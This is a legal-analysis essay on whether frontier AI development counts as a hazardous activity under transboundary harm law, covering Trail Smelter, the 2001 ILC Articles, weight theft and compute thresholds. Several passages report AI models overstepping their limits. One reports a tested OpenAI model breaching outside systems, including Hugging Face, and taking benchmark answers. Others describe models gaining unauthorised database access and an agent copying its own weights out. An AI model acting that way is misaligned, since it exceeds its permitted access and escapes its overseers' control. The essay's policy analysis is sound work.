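# Whether Frontier AI Development Is a Hazardous Activity Under Transboundary Harm Law

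## Escaped model weights and the law on harm across borders

The central principle of the international law on transboundary harm is the no-harm rule, under which a state must not let activities under its jurisdiction or control cause significant harm to other states. This body of law grew out of a dispute over smelter fumes on the border between Canada and the United States, and states have since applied it mostly to pollution, shared rivers and nuclear accidents. The fullest written account of what governments must do before an accident happens is the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. It consists of 19 articles (the 2001 Articles) and a paragraph-by-paragraph explanation (the commentary).

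Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. Private companies in a handful of countries develop most of them, but much of the harm that people fear from them would occur in other countries. For example, someone could use a model to attack a foreign power grid or to get expert help making a biological weapon. If a government lets a company build such a model, and thieves copy it and use it to harm people abroad, the government may have breached a duty to the injured states. Whether it has depends largely on whether developing frontier AI is a hazardous activity in the legal sense, which lawyers defined long before frontier models existed.

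### Model weights and how they escape

A frontier AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in computer files. To train the model, the developer passes huge quantities of text and other data through it, and software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. Training can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, but the finished weights take up only hundreds of gigabytes, or a few terabytes for a very large model, and fit on a few portable drives. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and modify it.

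When a company keeps its model's weights private, customers send requests to its servers, and the company can refuse a request, watch for misuse, close an account or switch the model off. These controls don't work on a copy of the weights run elsewhere. Training also makes most models tend to refuse dangerous requests, and a copy keeps this tendency, but whoever holds the weights can train much of it away for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to make.

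Weight escape happens when model weights leave their developer's control through theft, a leak or the model's own action. A thief may be an outside hacker, a foreign intelligence service or an employee. A leak happens when someone with permission to hold the weights passes them on. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public message board. A model working as an agent inside the company's systems could also copy its own weights to an outside machine if it had enough access. Weight escape does not include open release, in which the developer publishes the weights on purpose.

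No one can recall model weights once they have been copied. Unlike a theft of explosives, a theft of weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice for some time, and the thief can make further copies at almost no cost, each as good as the first. The copies run without any connection to the developer, and a court that orders one holder to delete a file cannot find out who else has one. The largest models still need servers full of expensive chips, which stops amateurs more than governments or organised criminals.

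Escaped model weights cause harm only when somebody uses the copy, perhaps in a third country and perhaps after altering the model. A state that complained would therefore have to connect a government's lax supervision of a company to damage several steps away. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the oldest authority it could cite, the connection was more direct because smoke from a Canadian smelter drifted into the United States.

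### What binds a state

No treaty yet deals specifically with the escape of model weights, so an injured state would have to rely mainly on customary international law. A customary rule exists when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that have agreed to it, a customary rule also binds states that never signed anything. Because custom is unwritten, lawyers have to infer it from diplomatic notes, statutes, declarations and court decisions, and they often agree that a rule exists but disagree about its scope.

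The International Law Commission's articles are not binding in themselves. The UN Charter tasks the General Assembly with encouraging both the codification of international law, which means writing down existing rules, and its progressive development, which means proposing new ones. The Commission does this work for the Assembly. If an article records a customary rule, states must follow that rule because it is custom. An article that goes beyond custom remains a proposal until states adopt it in a treaty or in their practice. The Commission invoked both purposes in the preamble to the 2001 Articles and did not label each article as one or the other, which leaves plenty of room to argue about which articles record custom.

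Judgments and arbitral awards bind only the states in the case, but later courts read them as evidence of the law. A single well-reasoned award can influence decisions for decades if there is little other authority on the point.

The standard for states across most of this field is due diligence, which means that a state that makes reasonable efforts to prevent harm has met its duty even if harm occurs. In its commentary on Article 3, the International Law Commission described the care required as that of a good government, with a legal system and enough administrative capacity to monitor what goes on in its territory. The care must be proportionate to the danger, and is much higher for an ultrahazardous activity, one that rarely goes wrong but can cause disaster when it does. Rich states owe more care than poor ones, but even the poorest owe some. Precautions that were once adequate may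 fall short as knowledge advances, and the Commission expected governments to keep up with changes in technology. Where a private company runs the activity, the state must set up suitable rules and apply them, but does not have to manage the operation itself.

The Commission cited two disputes that illustrate the idea. In 1986 chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, and the Swiss government acknowledged that it had lacked due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the United States sought compensation for damage done by Confederate warships built in British shipyards. Britain argued that a government need take only the care it ordinarily takes in its domestic affairs, while the United States argued for diligence in proportion to what was at stake. The arbitrators leaned towards the American definition and faulted the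 British case for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend insufficient laws. On that reasoning, a government could not excuse itself over escaped weights by arguing that its laws gave it no power over AI companies.

### Trail Smelter

The no-harm rule takes its modern form from a case about a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia. The smelter stood in a gorge of the Columbia River, about seven miles north of the border, and its smoke drifted down the valley into Stevens County, Washington, a dry district of small farms and dwindling forest. The tribunal set out the history of the dispute at length in *Trail smelter case* (1941), published in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards.

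In 1925 and 1927 the owner, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, put up two stacks 409 feet high and greatly increased production. The plant emitted about 4,700 tons of sulphur a month in 1924, 9,000 by 1926, and close to 10,000 by 1930. Each ton of sulphur makes roughly two tons of sulphur dioxide, a gas that injures crops and trees. J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, accepted that it had done damage, and paid a number of farmers. Those private settlements ended after 1928, when local people formed a Citizens' Protective Association whose members could not settle without the consent of a majority of its board.

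By then governments had taken over the dispute. The United States raised it with Canada in 1927, and in 1928 the two countries referred it to the International Joint Commission, a standing body they had set up under a 1909 treaty on boundary waters. In 1931 the commission assessed the damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. The company built plants to turn waste sulphur into acid and fertiliser, and emissions fell to 3,400 tons a month in 1932, partly because of the Depression, but then began to rise again. In February 1933 the United States told Canada that the damage was continuing.

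Canada and the United States signed a convention at Ottawa on 15 April 1935, in which Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 for damage before 1932 and to arbitrate over any later damage. A tribunal of three, with a Belgian chairman and one member from each country, was to decide whether the smelter had caused damage since the start of 1932, what compensation was due, whether the smelter had to stop causing damage, and what controls it should operate under. The governments told the tribunal to apply American law on such questions as well as international law, and to consider their wish for a solution just to all concerned.

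The tribunal gave its first award on 16 April 1938. It found damage between January 1932 and October 1937 and awarded $78,000, of which $16,000 was for timberland and $62,000 for other land. It rejected the rest of the American claim. The United States had not proved injury to livestock beyond the loss of fodder, or any damage to property in the nearby town of Northport. The tribunal refused to compensate local businesses for trade lost because their customers were poorer, calling that loss "too indirect, remote, and uncertain". It also refused to reimburse the US government for its investigations, which the government had claimed under the heading of a violation of sovereignty. The refusal to compensate lost trade would be a problem for anyone bringing a claim about AI, since much of the feared damage is economic and would reach victims through several intermediaries.

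The tribunal did not yet know enough to set permanent controls, so it ordered a trial period of about two and a half years, with a meteorologist at the smelter and instruments to record wind and gas. The final award followed on 11 March 1941. No further damage had occurred since October 1937, so the remaining legal question was what Canada owed in future. The tribunal knew of no international decision on air pollution and had been shown none on water pollution, so it turned to US Supreme Court rulings on similar disputes between American states. Missouri had failed to stop Illinois from sending sewage down to the Mississippi, but Georgia had won an order against a smelter in Tennessee.

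The tribunal concluded from these decisions that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state's territory or to the property or people there. The case must be "of serious consequence", and "clear and convincing evidence" must establish the injury. Both thresholds have close parallels in the Supreme Court's cases. The tribunal held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct, although a private company owned the smelter, and told the Canadian government to make sure that this conduct complied with Canada's obligations.

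The tribunal set hourly limits on the smelter's sulphur emissions that varied with the season, time of day, wind and turbulence, from zero in bad conditions around dawn to 11 tons in excellent ones. The United States was to receive compensation for any further damage, even if the smelter had obeyed every rule, once the two governments had arranged for claims. This is stricter than due diligence, under which a state that has taken proper care owes nothing for an accident. The tribunal also allowed up to $7,500 towards American monitoring for any year in which the governments found damage. Canada owed $428,000 in total, excluding interest and those contingent payments.

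The 1941 Trail Smelter conclusion is somewhat weaker authority than lawyers imply when they quote it like a statute. Canada had consented to the arbitration and, in the convention that set it up, had accepted responsibility for the damage. It also did not dispute the general principle that a state must protect others from injury by people within its jurisdiction. The parties had chosen American law, so the tribunal relied mostly on American cases and found, on rather thin international authority, that international law agreed. The conclusion's wording covers "injury by fumes", and the order to the smelter applied only while "the present conditions in the Columbia River Valley" lasted.

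The facts also strongly favoured the claimant. One plant emitted one gas, recorders on both sides of the border measured it, and the damage had already happened. Nobody asked the tribunal whether a state must guard against a disaster that has never occurred and that depends on what a third party later does. The closest it came was a brief discussion of a Swiss case about a shooting range in the canton of Argovia that endangered people in neighbouring Soleure. The Swiss Federal Court first stopped the shooting, then let it resume once Argovia had improved the range, and said that Soleure went too far in demanding that all danger be removed.

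Two elements of the award apply fairly easily to AI. A state can be held responsible for what a private company does, and the injury can be to people and property as well as to land and air. A claimant would need to rely on later law for anything more.

### From Stockholm to the 2001 Articles

In 1972, states at the UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm adopted the idea as a general principle. Under Principle 21 of their declaration, states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources and a responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states, or of areas such as the high seas that belong to no state. Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration repeated this in 1992. Neither declaration is a treaty, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, treated the obligation as part of international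 law in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The rule no longer mentioned fumes, but it now referred to damage to the "environment", a term that is difficult to apply to a computer file.

The Commission had started on the subject between the two conferences. Pemmaraju (2023) recounts the history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. He was the Commission's last special rapporteur on the topic, the member in charge of preparing drafts, and saw the Articles through to adoption (the Commission's records call him Sreenivasa Rao). Since 1955 the Commission had been working on state responsibility, the law on what follows when a state does something unlawful. That work did not cover lawful activities such as nuclear power and space flight, where a state might injure its neighbours even if it took every care. In 1978 the Commission put this on its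 agenda as a separate topic and assigned it to Robert Quentin-Baxter.

Quentin-Baxter wanted rules that balanced the freedom to act against the duty not to injure, so that dangerous but useful activities could continue under agreed conditions. His outline of 1982 and 1983 was based on a state's duty to contain any danger that arises in its territory, if possible on terms agreed with the states exposed to it. Under the outline, a state's failure to take the required steps would not by itself have given anyone a right of action.

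The Commission appointed Julio Barbosa in 1985, after his predecessor's death, and he produced twelve reports over the next eleven years. The draft of Article 1 that he proposed in 1986 already contained the phrase "physical consequences". Much of the debate in his time was about who should pay. He first proposed that the state should be strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault, and critics objected that the activities were lawful. Developing countries had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, at a chemical plant controlled by an American company, and did not want a host government to answer for risks that only the foreign company understood. A country that hosts a foreign AI developer's data centre could raise the same objection today.

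The International Law Commission dealt with the difficulty by splitting the topic. An earlier draft had treated prevention and the distribution of losses as parts of one subject. In 1997, with Pemmaraju in charge, the Commission decided to finish prevention first. It adopted a draft in 1998 and the final 19 articles in 2001, recommending that states turn them into a convention. In 2006 it adopted separate principles on who bears the loss. The 2001 Articles therefore cover what a state must do before harm occurs and contain little on compensation for an injured state.

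### The four criteria of Article 1

The Articles apply only to activities within the scope set by Article 1. In its commentary, the International Law Commission divided that scope into four criteria, all of which an activity must meet. It took one of them from the definitions in Article 2.

To count as hazardous under transboundary harm law, an activity must first be one that international law does not prohibit. This condition lets a state that feels threatened demand precautions without first proving that the activity is unlawful. But the state cannot veto the activity, and a failure to take precautions does not make the activity itself illegal. Frontier AI development easily meets this condition, since no general rule of international law forbids it.

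The activity must also take place, or be planned to take place, in a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. That state is the state of origin. If more than one state has a claim to jurisdiction, the state of origin is normally the one where the activity takes place, which could matter when a company with its head office in one country trains a model in another. "Control" mainly covers states that run a place without legal title to it, such as occupying powers.

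The activity must also carry a risk of causing significant transboundary harm. The Commission defined harm more broadly than the Stockholm Declaration did, covering harm to persons, property or the environment. The two states need not share a border. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial, a lower threshold than the "serious consequence" of Trail Smelter. Likelihood and size are considered together, so a high probability of significant harm qualifies, and so does a low probability of disastrous harm. Arguments for bringing AI under the Articles will mostly rely on the low probability of disastrous harm.

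The last requirement, the physical consequences test, is that the harm abroad result from the activity's physical consequences. The Commission adopted it to keep the project manageable, and in particular to exclude harm that one country's monetary or socio-economic policies cause in another. The test clearly covers a burst dam and excludes a rise in interest rates, but it is hard to say whether it covers stolen software that a criminal uses to shut down a hospital.

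The Commission considered adding a list of hazardous activities but decided against it because it thought any list would be incomplete and would soon go out of date as technology changed. The lack of any mention of AI is therefore not evidence either way, and whether AI development qualifies has to be argued from the four criteria.

### Where the Articles stand now

No convention has followed from the Articles. The General Assembly took note of them in 2001, annexed them to a resolution in 2007, and has repeatedly commended them to governments since. The International Law Commission's web page on the topic, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, listed no treaty based on them as of July 2015.

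States debated the question again in October 2022 in the Sixth Committee, the UN General Assembly's legal committee. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts*, a press summary of the debate, reports that Egypt favoured a binding convention and Micronesia was open to one. Antigua and Barbuda, speaking for the small island states, wanted greater clarity about what states owe one another, mainly with climate change and plastic waste in mind. Türkiye wanted the texts to remain non-binding guidance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand, speaking jointly as CANZ, saw "little to be gained" from a convention and argued that governments and courts already use the Articles as they are. Speaking for the United States, Bigge (2022), in *U.S. Remarks at a Meeting of the Sixth Committee*, praised the Articles as an innovative step but described them as a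 resource for action in specific contexts, never meant as the basis of a global treaty. The US position matters here because several leading frontier developers are American companies.

The committee approved another draft resolution on the Articles without a vote on 7 November 2022, according to its report, *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (UN General Assembly, 2022). The draft commended the Articles again, invited further comments, including on a possible convention, and placed the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly had adopted a resolution on the Articles every three years from 2007 onwards, so the five-year gap suggests little urgency. Lawyers outside the UN still cite the Articles. The Institute of International Law (2025), a private body of scholars and judges,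 recalled them alongside the Stockholm and Rio declarations in a resolution on environmental harm beyond national jurisdiction.

The Articles may still bind states indirectly, to the extent that they record customary law. Pemmaraju argues that their main principles now do, citing a series of decisions. The International Court of Justice addressed due diligence and the duty to cooperate in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. A chamber of the law of the sea tribunal did so in 2011 for deep-seabed mining, and the Court returned to the subject in 2015 in two cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua about dredging and road-building along another river. Pemmaraju worked on the Articles himself, but the decisions do support him on the core duties of care, assessment and cooperation. They help less with scope, because they all involved water, earth or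 the seabed, and no judge had to decide how the law applies when the dangerous thing is information.

A government that wanted to hold another to account over escaped weights would first have to establish whether the 2001 Articles cover the development of a frontier model. That depends on which part of a developer's work counts as the activity, how large the risk is, and above all whether harm can be a physical consequence of that work when it begins with a copied file and results from someone else's decision to misuse it. If the Articles do not apply, customary law still might. The Commission adopted the physical consequences test to limit its own project, and that limit does not necessarily apply to customary law. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice described a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states'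 rights, and it did not mention pollution, though its 2025 opinion on climate change was about environmental harm. Pemmaraju thought that some of the duties might extend to cyberattacks, which is the closest he comes to discussing escaped weights.

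## Which activity would be hazardous: training, storing, serving or releasing a model

The 2001 Articles apply to activities, and "frontier AI development" covers several of them. A company trains a model, stores the weights, serves the model to customers, and sometimes publishes the weights for anyone to download. The danger of weight escape differs among these activities, so a state that complains has to specify which one it considers hazardous.

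### Training, storage, serving and open release

A model's weights become more worth stealing as training proceeds. Developers save copies at intervals so that a hardware fault does not erase weeks of work, and a thief with enough chips could take an unfinished copy and continue training it. Testing is also dangerous because developers often let the model act as an agent with tools and some network access. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, recounts how OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards, which led to at least four breaches of outside systems. One belonged to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Only the answers to a benchmark test are known to have been taken, and Porcaro mentions no loss of weights. But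 a model that can break out of a test might also be able to copy itself to an outside system.

Storage lasts the longest of the four activities. Backups and retired models remain worth stealing for as long as a thief could use them, and the developer does not intend any of them to leave its control. The danger depends mostly on security, including how many employees can access the files and whether the machines are connected to the internet. A developer that keeps a model offline and under tight control can make its escape very unlikely.

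Serving a model requires keeping its weights on machines that answer requests from the internet, so the developer cannot keep them offline. A popular model runs on many machines, often in a cloud company's data centres and sometimes abroad. The developer may give these hosts copies of the weights but does not intend to lose control of them. A country where a data centre serves a foreign company's model would probably be the state of origin for that activity, even if it had no say in the training. Where several states have jurisdiction over an activity, the International Law Commission expected each of them to meet the duties of prevention, jointly when appropriate. Customers can also misuse a served model while its weights remain under the company's control, though the company can then close their accounts.

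Open release is the only one of these activities in which the developer intends the weights to leave. That intention is a weak reason to place release outside the Articles, although the Commission referred to the probability of an accident when explaining the word "risk". Article 1 covers any activity that involves a risk of significant harm, and the smelter at Trail emitted smoke deliberately. An injured state would still have to show that publication carried a risk of harm abroad, and many people download open weights for research or ordinary business.

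Storing and serving a model are the strongest candidates for a hazardous activity when the risk is weight escape in the strict sense, and training is also a strong candidate once it has produced weights worth taking.

### Why the Commission made no list

The Commission did not include a list of hazardous activities, so governments have more of this analysis to do themselves. During the drafting, some suggested an annex that states could lengthen or shorten later, perhaps through their own legislation. The Commission objected that any list would soon be out of date and that risk depends mainly on the particular application, the context and the manner of operation. It made an exception to the second point for certain ultrahazardous activities, such as those in the nuclear field and outer space, most of which already had special rules.

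On that reasoning, "training a frontier model" would have been a poor entry on a list even if the Commission had foreseen it. Suppose two companies hold equally capable models, one on an isolated machine that a dozen people can reach and the other on a network open to thousands of staff. The second company's storage is far more likely to lead to an escape. One argument for blanket coverage is that frontier AI, like nuclear power, is dangerous however carefully people do it. That is hard to accept for frontier models in general, but more persuasive for a model that tests have shown can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

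States are free to list hazardous activities in their own laws or in regional and bilateral agreements. Some environmental treaties, for example, list oil refineries and power stations.

### Models that turn out to be dangerous later

Developers do not fully know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it, and sometimes they discover capabilities months later. The Commission anticipated the general problem, using the example of a reservoir. A perfectly safe reservoir may become dangerous after an earthquake, and its continued operation is then an activity involving risk. New scientific knowledge can have the same effect by revealing an existing weakness in the structure.

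Stored weights do not change, so a late discovery about a model is usually more like the hidden weakness than the earthquake. Further training is more like the earthquake because it alters the weights. A company might finish a model, find nothing alarming, and learn six months later that outside researchers have used it to get detailed help with a cyberattack. Storing and serving the model would then carry a known risk, and the Articles could apply to both even if they had not applied to the training.

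Whether the Articles applied to the original training depends on what a properly informed observer would or should have known at the time. They can apply even if the company sincerely believed its model was safe, but not on the basis of harm that nobody could have foreseen. Governments cannot rely on having failed to look for risks, because Article 3 includes a continuing duty to identify risky activities. It would also be hard to argue now that dangerous abilities in a new frontier model are unforeseeable. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

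The reservoir example is little help with open release. A dam's owner can lower the water, and a company can take a stored model offline, but a developer that has published a model's weights has no operation left to suspend. Its government could order websites under its jurisdiction to remove the files, but that would only slow new downloads. The duty of prevention would therefore have to apply before publication to be of much use.

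### Where to draw the line

No government can examine every AI model closely, so most regulators use training compute as a simple test for which ones deserve attention. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ and applies to anyone who has trained such a model or started to, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports reference points near 10²⁶ in South Korean law and a Chinese standards framework, and a comparable threshold in a draft bill in the US Congress.

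California's law also requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider such definitions every year and sets criteria for judging them. The criteria, listed on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, include whether developers can tell before training that the definition will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two, since a developer plans its computing budget in advance and the test is a single number.

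Compute is a poor measure of danger, however. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expected that more models could cross California's threshold over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits algorithmic progress, which gets more out of each operation. A threshold of 10²⁶ applied model by model would therefore miss most of what a leading developer released that year. A threshold of 10²⁵ would catch more, but it too would miss more models as methods improved.

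Outsiders also struggle to verify the number. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov wrote that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶. He had earlier estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ for the company's Opus 4 models, but lowered the estimate after the disclosure. A foreign government that relied on outside estimates could make the same mistake.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan objects that those later stages can add a lot of ability without changing the loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example in which three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.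 Thieves could also train stolen weights further, so a measurement from an early stage may understate how capable a stolen model could become.

Measured capability is closer to what Article 1 requires, because the risk depends on what someone could do with the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of key steps in a biological attack, with and without a model, to measure how much the model improves their success. But this test can be run only once a model exists, which is too late for a government deciding whether to allow the training. METR, an independent evaluator, has also reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

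Developers classify their own models too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, a level on its own scale of safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, agreed with that decision but thought the process behind it was breaking down. A company has an interest in a low rating, but a low rating would not protect its government, because the Commission's test is what an informed observer should have known. A high rating would be damaging evidence against that government, which could hardly deny knowing about a risk the developer had announced.

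The most sensible approach is probably to use compute to decide which models to test and capability to decide which are dangerous. The GCSP article describes a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, to combine a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations with demonstrated capability, with reviews as algorithms improve. On Kaplan's figures, even the bottom of that band already appears too high. None of these tests measures how well a company guards its weights, which matters at least as much for escape.

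### The ultrahazardous label in American law

Some American lawyers and campaigners want domestic law to treat frontier AI as ultrahazardous. People who sue for injuries under American tort law usually have to prove negligence. But courts impose strict liability, which requires no such proof, for harm caused by a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that stay seriously dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues that advanced AI qualifies because its makers themselves describe growing hacking ability and imperfect safeguards.

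The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would declare the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, another term for ultrahazardous. Developers would be strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm, which means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 people with substantial injury or illness, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months. They could not avoid liability by showing that the model had acted on its own.

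The bill combines a compute test for developers with a capability test for models. The developer must have carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, and the model must work across at least two domains, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing catastrophic harm. A company that had met the compute test once would therefore be liable for a later model that used less compute. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, applies the compute test to the model instead, which would exclude most of the Claude models of 2026.

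Under the bill, a developer that openly released its weights would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from their use, including harm from models that other people derived from them. Independent companies that host or serve the model would be exempt. The bill has no specific rule on storage or theft, so a developer whose weights had been stolen could argue that the thief, not the developer, was the legal cause of the harm. Porcaro applies the same label to different activities, and suggests that a hosting provider and a user might share liability when they test or use a model.

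There is a respectable case against both. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the label to risks of physical injury and property damage, not to stolen data or financial loss. American courts have also declined to treat handgun sales as ultrahazardous, partly because the danger comes from how buyers use the guns. In a 1990 case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, Judge Richard Posner reasoned that activities, not substances, are ultrahazardous, and refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. An AI company could likewise argue that negligence law is enough because good security prevents most thefts of weights.

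The Institute replies that victims cannot prove negligence when only the company has the evidence. That is a real difficulty, but legislators could also address it by requiring disclosure or shifting the burden of proof. Strict liability could still fail to compensate victims fully, because a catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth and the bill does not require insurance.

Even if a state enacted the bill, the question in international law would remain open, because a tort statute determines which private party pays after an injury, while the 2001 Articles set out what a government must do beforehand. In its summary, the Institute calls frontier development ultrahazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". That condition would make no sense in a duty of prevention, which applies before any harm occurs.

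California's SB 53 shows how much a law can miss when it is triggered only by harm. As enacted, it required developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it caused death or bodily injury. The state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

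The word "ultrahazardous" also has different consequences in the two systems. In American law it makes a company liable without fault, while under the Articles it only raises the level of care that a state owes. A government whose own law declared frontier AI abnormally dangerous would still find it hard to tell another state that it had seen no risk. Similar laws in many countries might eventually help show a customary rule, if states passed them because they believed international law required it. On the reasoning of the *Alabama* award, a government could not excuse itself by leaving the label out of its statutes.

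## Whether the risk is large enough to count

The 2001 Articles apply to frontier AI only if it carries a large enough risk of harm abroad, whatever label a government gives it. Article 2(a) defines that risk without using numbers. A state that complained about another country's AI companies would have to estimate how likely model weights are to be leaked or stolen, what people would do with them, and how much damage would follow.

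### How the Articles define the risk

The International Law Commission defined "risk of causing significant transboundary harm" as a single phrase instead of defining risk and harm separately. It drew on a 1990 UN code of conduct for Europe on accidental pollution of rivers and lakes, which defines risk as the combined effect of an event's probability and its magnitude. Probability and magnitude have to reach the threshold only in combination.

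The two cases that Article 2(a) names, likely significant harm and unlikely disaster, are the ends of a range. The Commission used the word "includes" to show that combinations in between can also qualify. A very low probability of merely significant harm does not qualify, because governments would otherwise owe duties of prevention over virtually any activity in their territory. The commentary contains no matching exclusion for a very low probability of disaster, so it is unclear whether any disaster is too unlikely to count.

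The Commission considers whether harm is "significant" to be more a question of fact than of law. The harm must have a real and objectively measurable detrimental effect on something such as health, industry, property or agriculture in the other state. An attack that shut down a hospital network would easily meet this test, but a general loss of trust in online information would be hard to measure. The Commission also accepted that the word involves a value judgement that changes over time. A week without computers, which might have been a nuisance to a hospital in 1985, would delay operations today.

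The test is what a properly informed observer should have known at the time, so neither later harm nor years without an accident can prove whether there was a risk beforehand. A state also does not have to wait for harm before it complains. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, finds the same position in customary law after the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion. A government that neglects its precautions may break the law even if no harm results, and the other state has to prove harm only if it wants compensation.

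Lawyers still use the Commission's formula. The Institute of International Law repeated it almost word for word in its 2025 resolution and added long-term impacts. The climate opinion also combines probability with severity.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that one company's weights have a 2% chance of escaping in any year, that an escape has a 5% chance of leading to a disaster abroad, and that the disaster would kill 10,000 people. The yearly chance of disaster is then 0.1%. Multiplying by 10,000 deaths gives an average of 10 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody would die. The table changes one figure at a time.

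| Case | Chance of escape per year | Chance that an escape leads to disaster | Deaths in a disaster | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2% | 5% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Better security | 0.2% | 5% | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Worse security | 10% | 5% | 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| Model less useful to attackers | 2% | 0.5% | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
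| Model more useful to attackers | 2% | 20% | 10,000 | 1 in 250 | 40 |
| Smaller disaster | 2% | 5% | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Larger disaster | 2% | 5% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

The size of the disaster makes the most difference here and is also the figure people know least about. Of the three, security is the easiest for a government to change, because it can order a company to guard its model weights better but has little influence over a thief abroad.

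The Articles do not settle whether these results are large enough. The Commission referred to the "combined effect" of probability and harm but did not say that the two should be multiplied. A factory whose fumes killed ten people across the border every year would have the same expected deaths as the starting case, and it would clearly qualify. The company's government would have a weak argument if it claimed that 1 in 1,000 is too remote, because the Commission gave nuclear activities as an example of ultrahazardous ones, and nuclear regulators commonly expect serious damage to a reactor core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation.

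The result also depends on the period and on whose activities are counted. Over ten years, the yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 grows to about 1 in 100. If six companies in one country each ran the same risk, that country's yearly chance would be about 6 in 1,000. One could argue for counting each company separately, because Article 1 refers to activities, or for combining their risks, because the duty of prevention falls on the state. Deaths inside the state of origin do not count as transboundary harm. The other deaths might occur in one foreign country or in fifty, and the Commission did not say how much of the risk a state must face before it can complain.

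Multiplying the average chance of theft by the average chance that a thief causes mass deaths can also mislead, because both chances depend on who the attacker is. A foreign intelligence service is the attacker most able to steal the weights, but it may want them for spying or for its own AI industry. A terrorist group would be more likely to cause mass deaths but much less likely to get through the security. A proper estimate would calculate the risk from each kind of attacker separately and then add up the results.

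### How likely weights are to escape

The usual standard for weight security comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes 38 ways of attacking weights and five levels of security. The report estimates how feasible each attack would be for each kind of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to states with very large resources.

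*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies at roughly level 3. That level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a state that makes a serious effort. RAND has since applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, the research knowledge used to build models. It found that most frontier developers might already take the measures required at the lower levels, and that insights are harder to protect than weights because they are more widely distributed.

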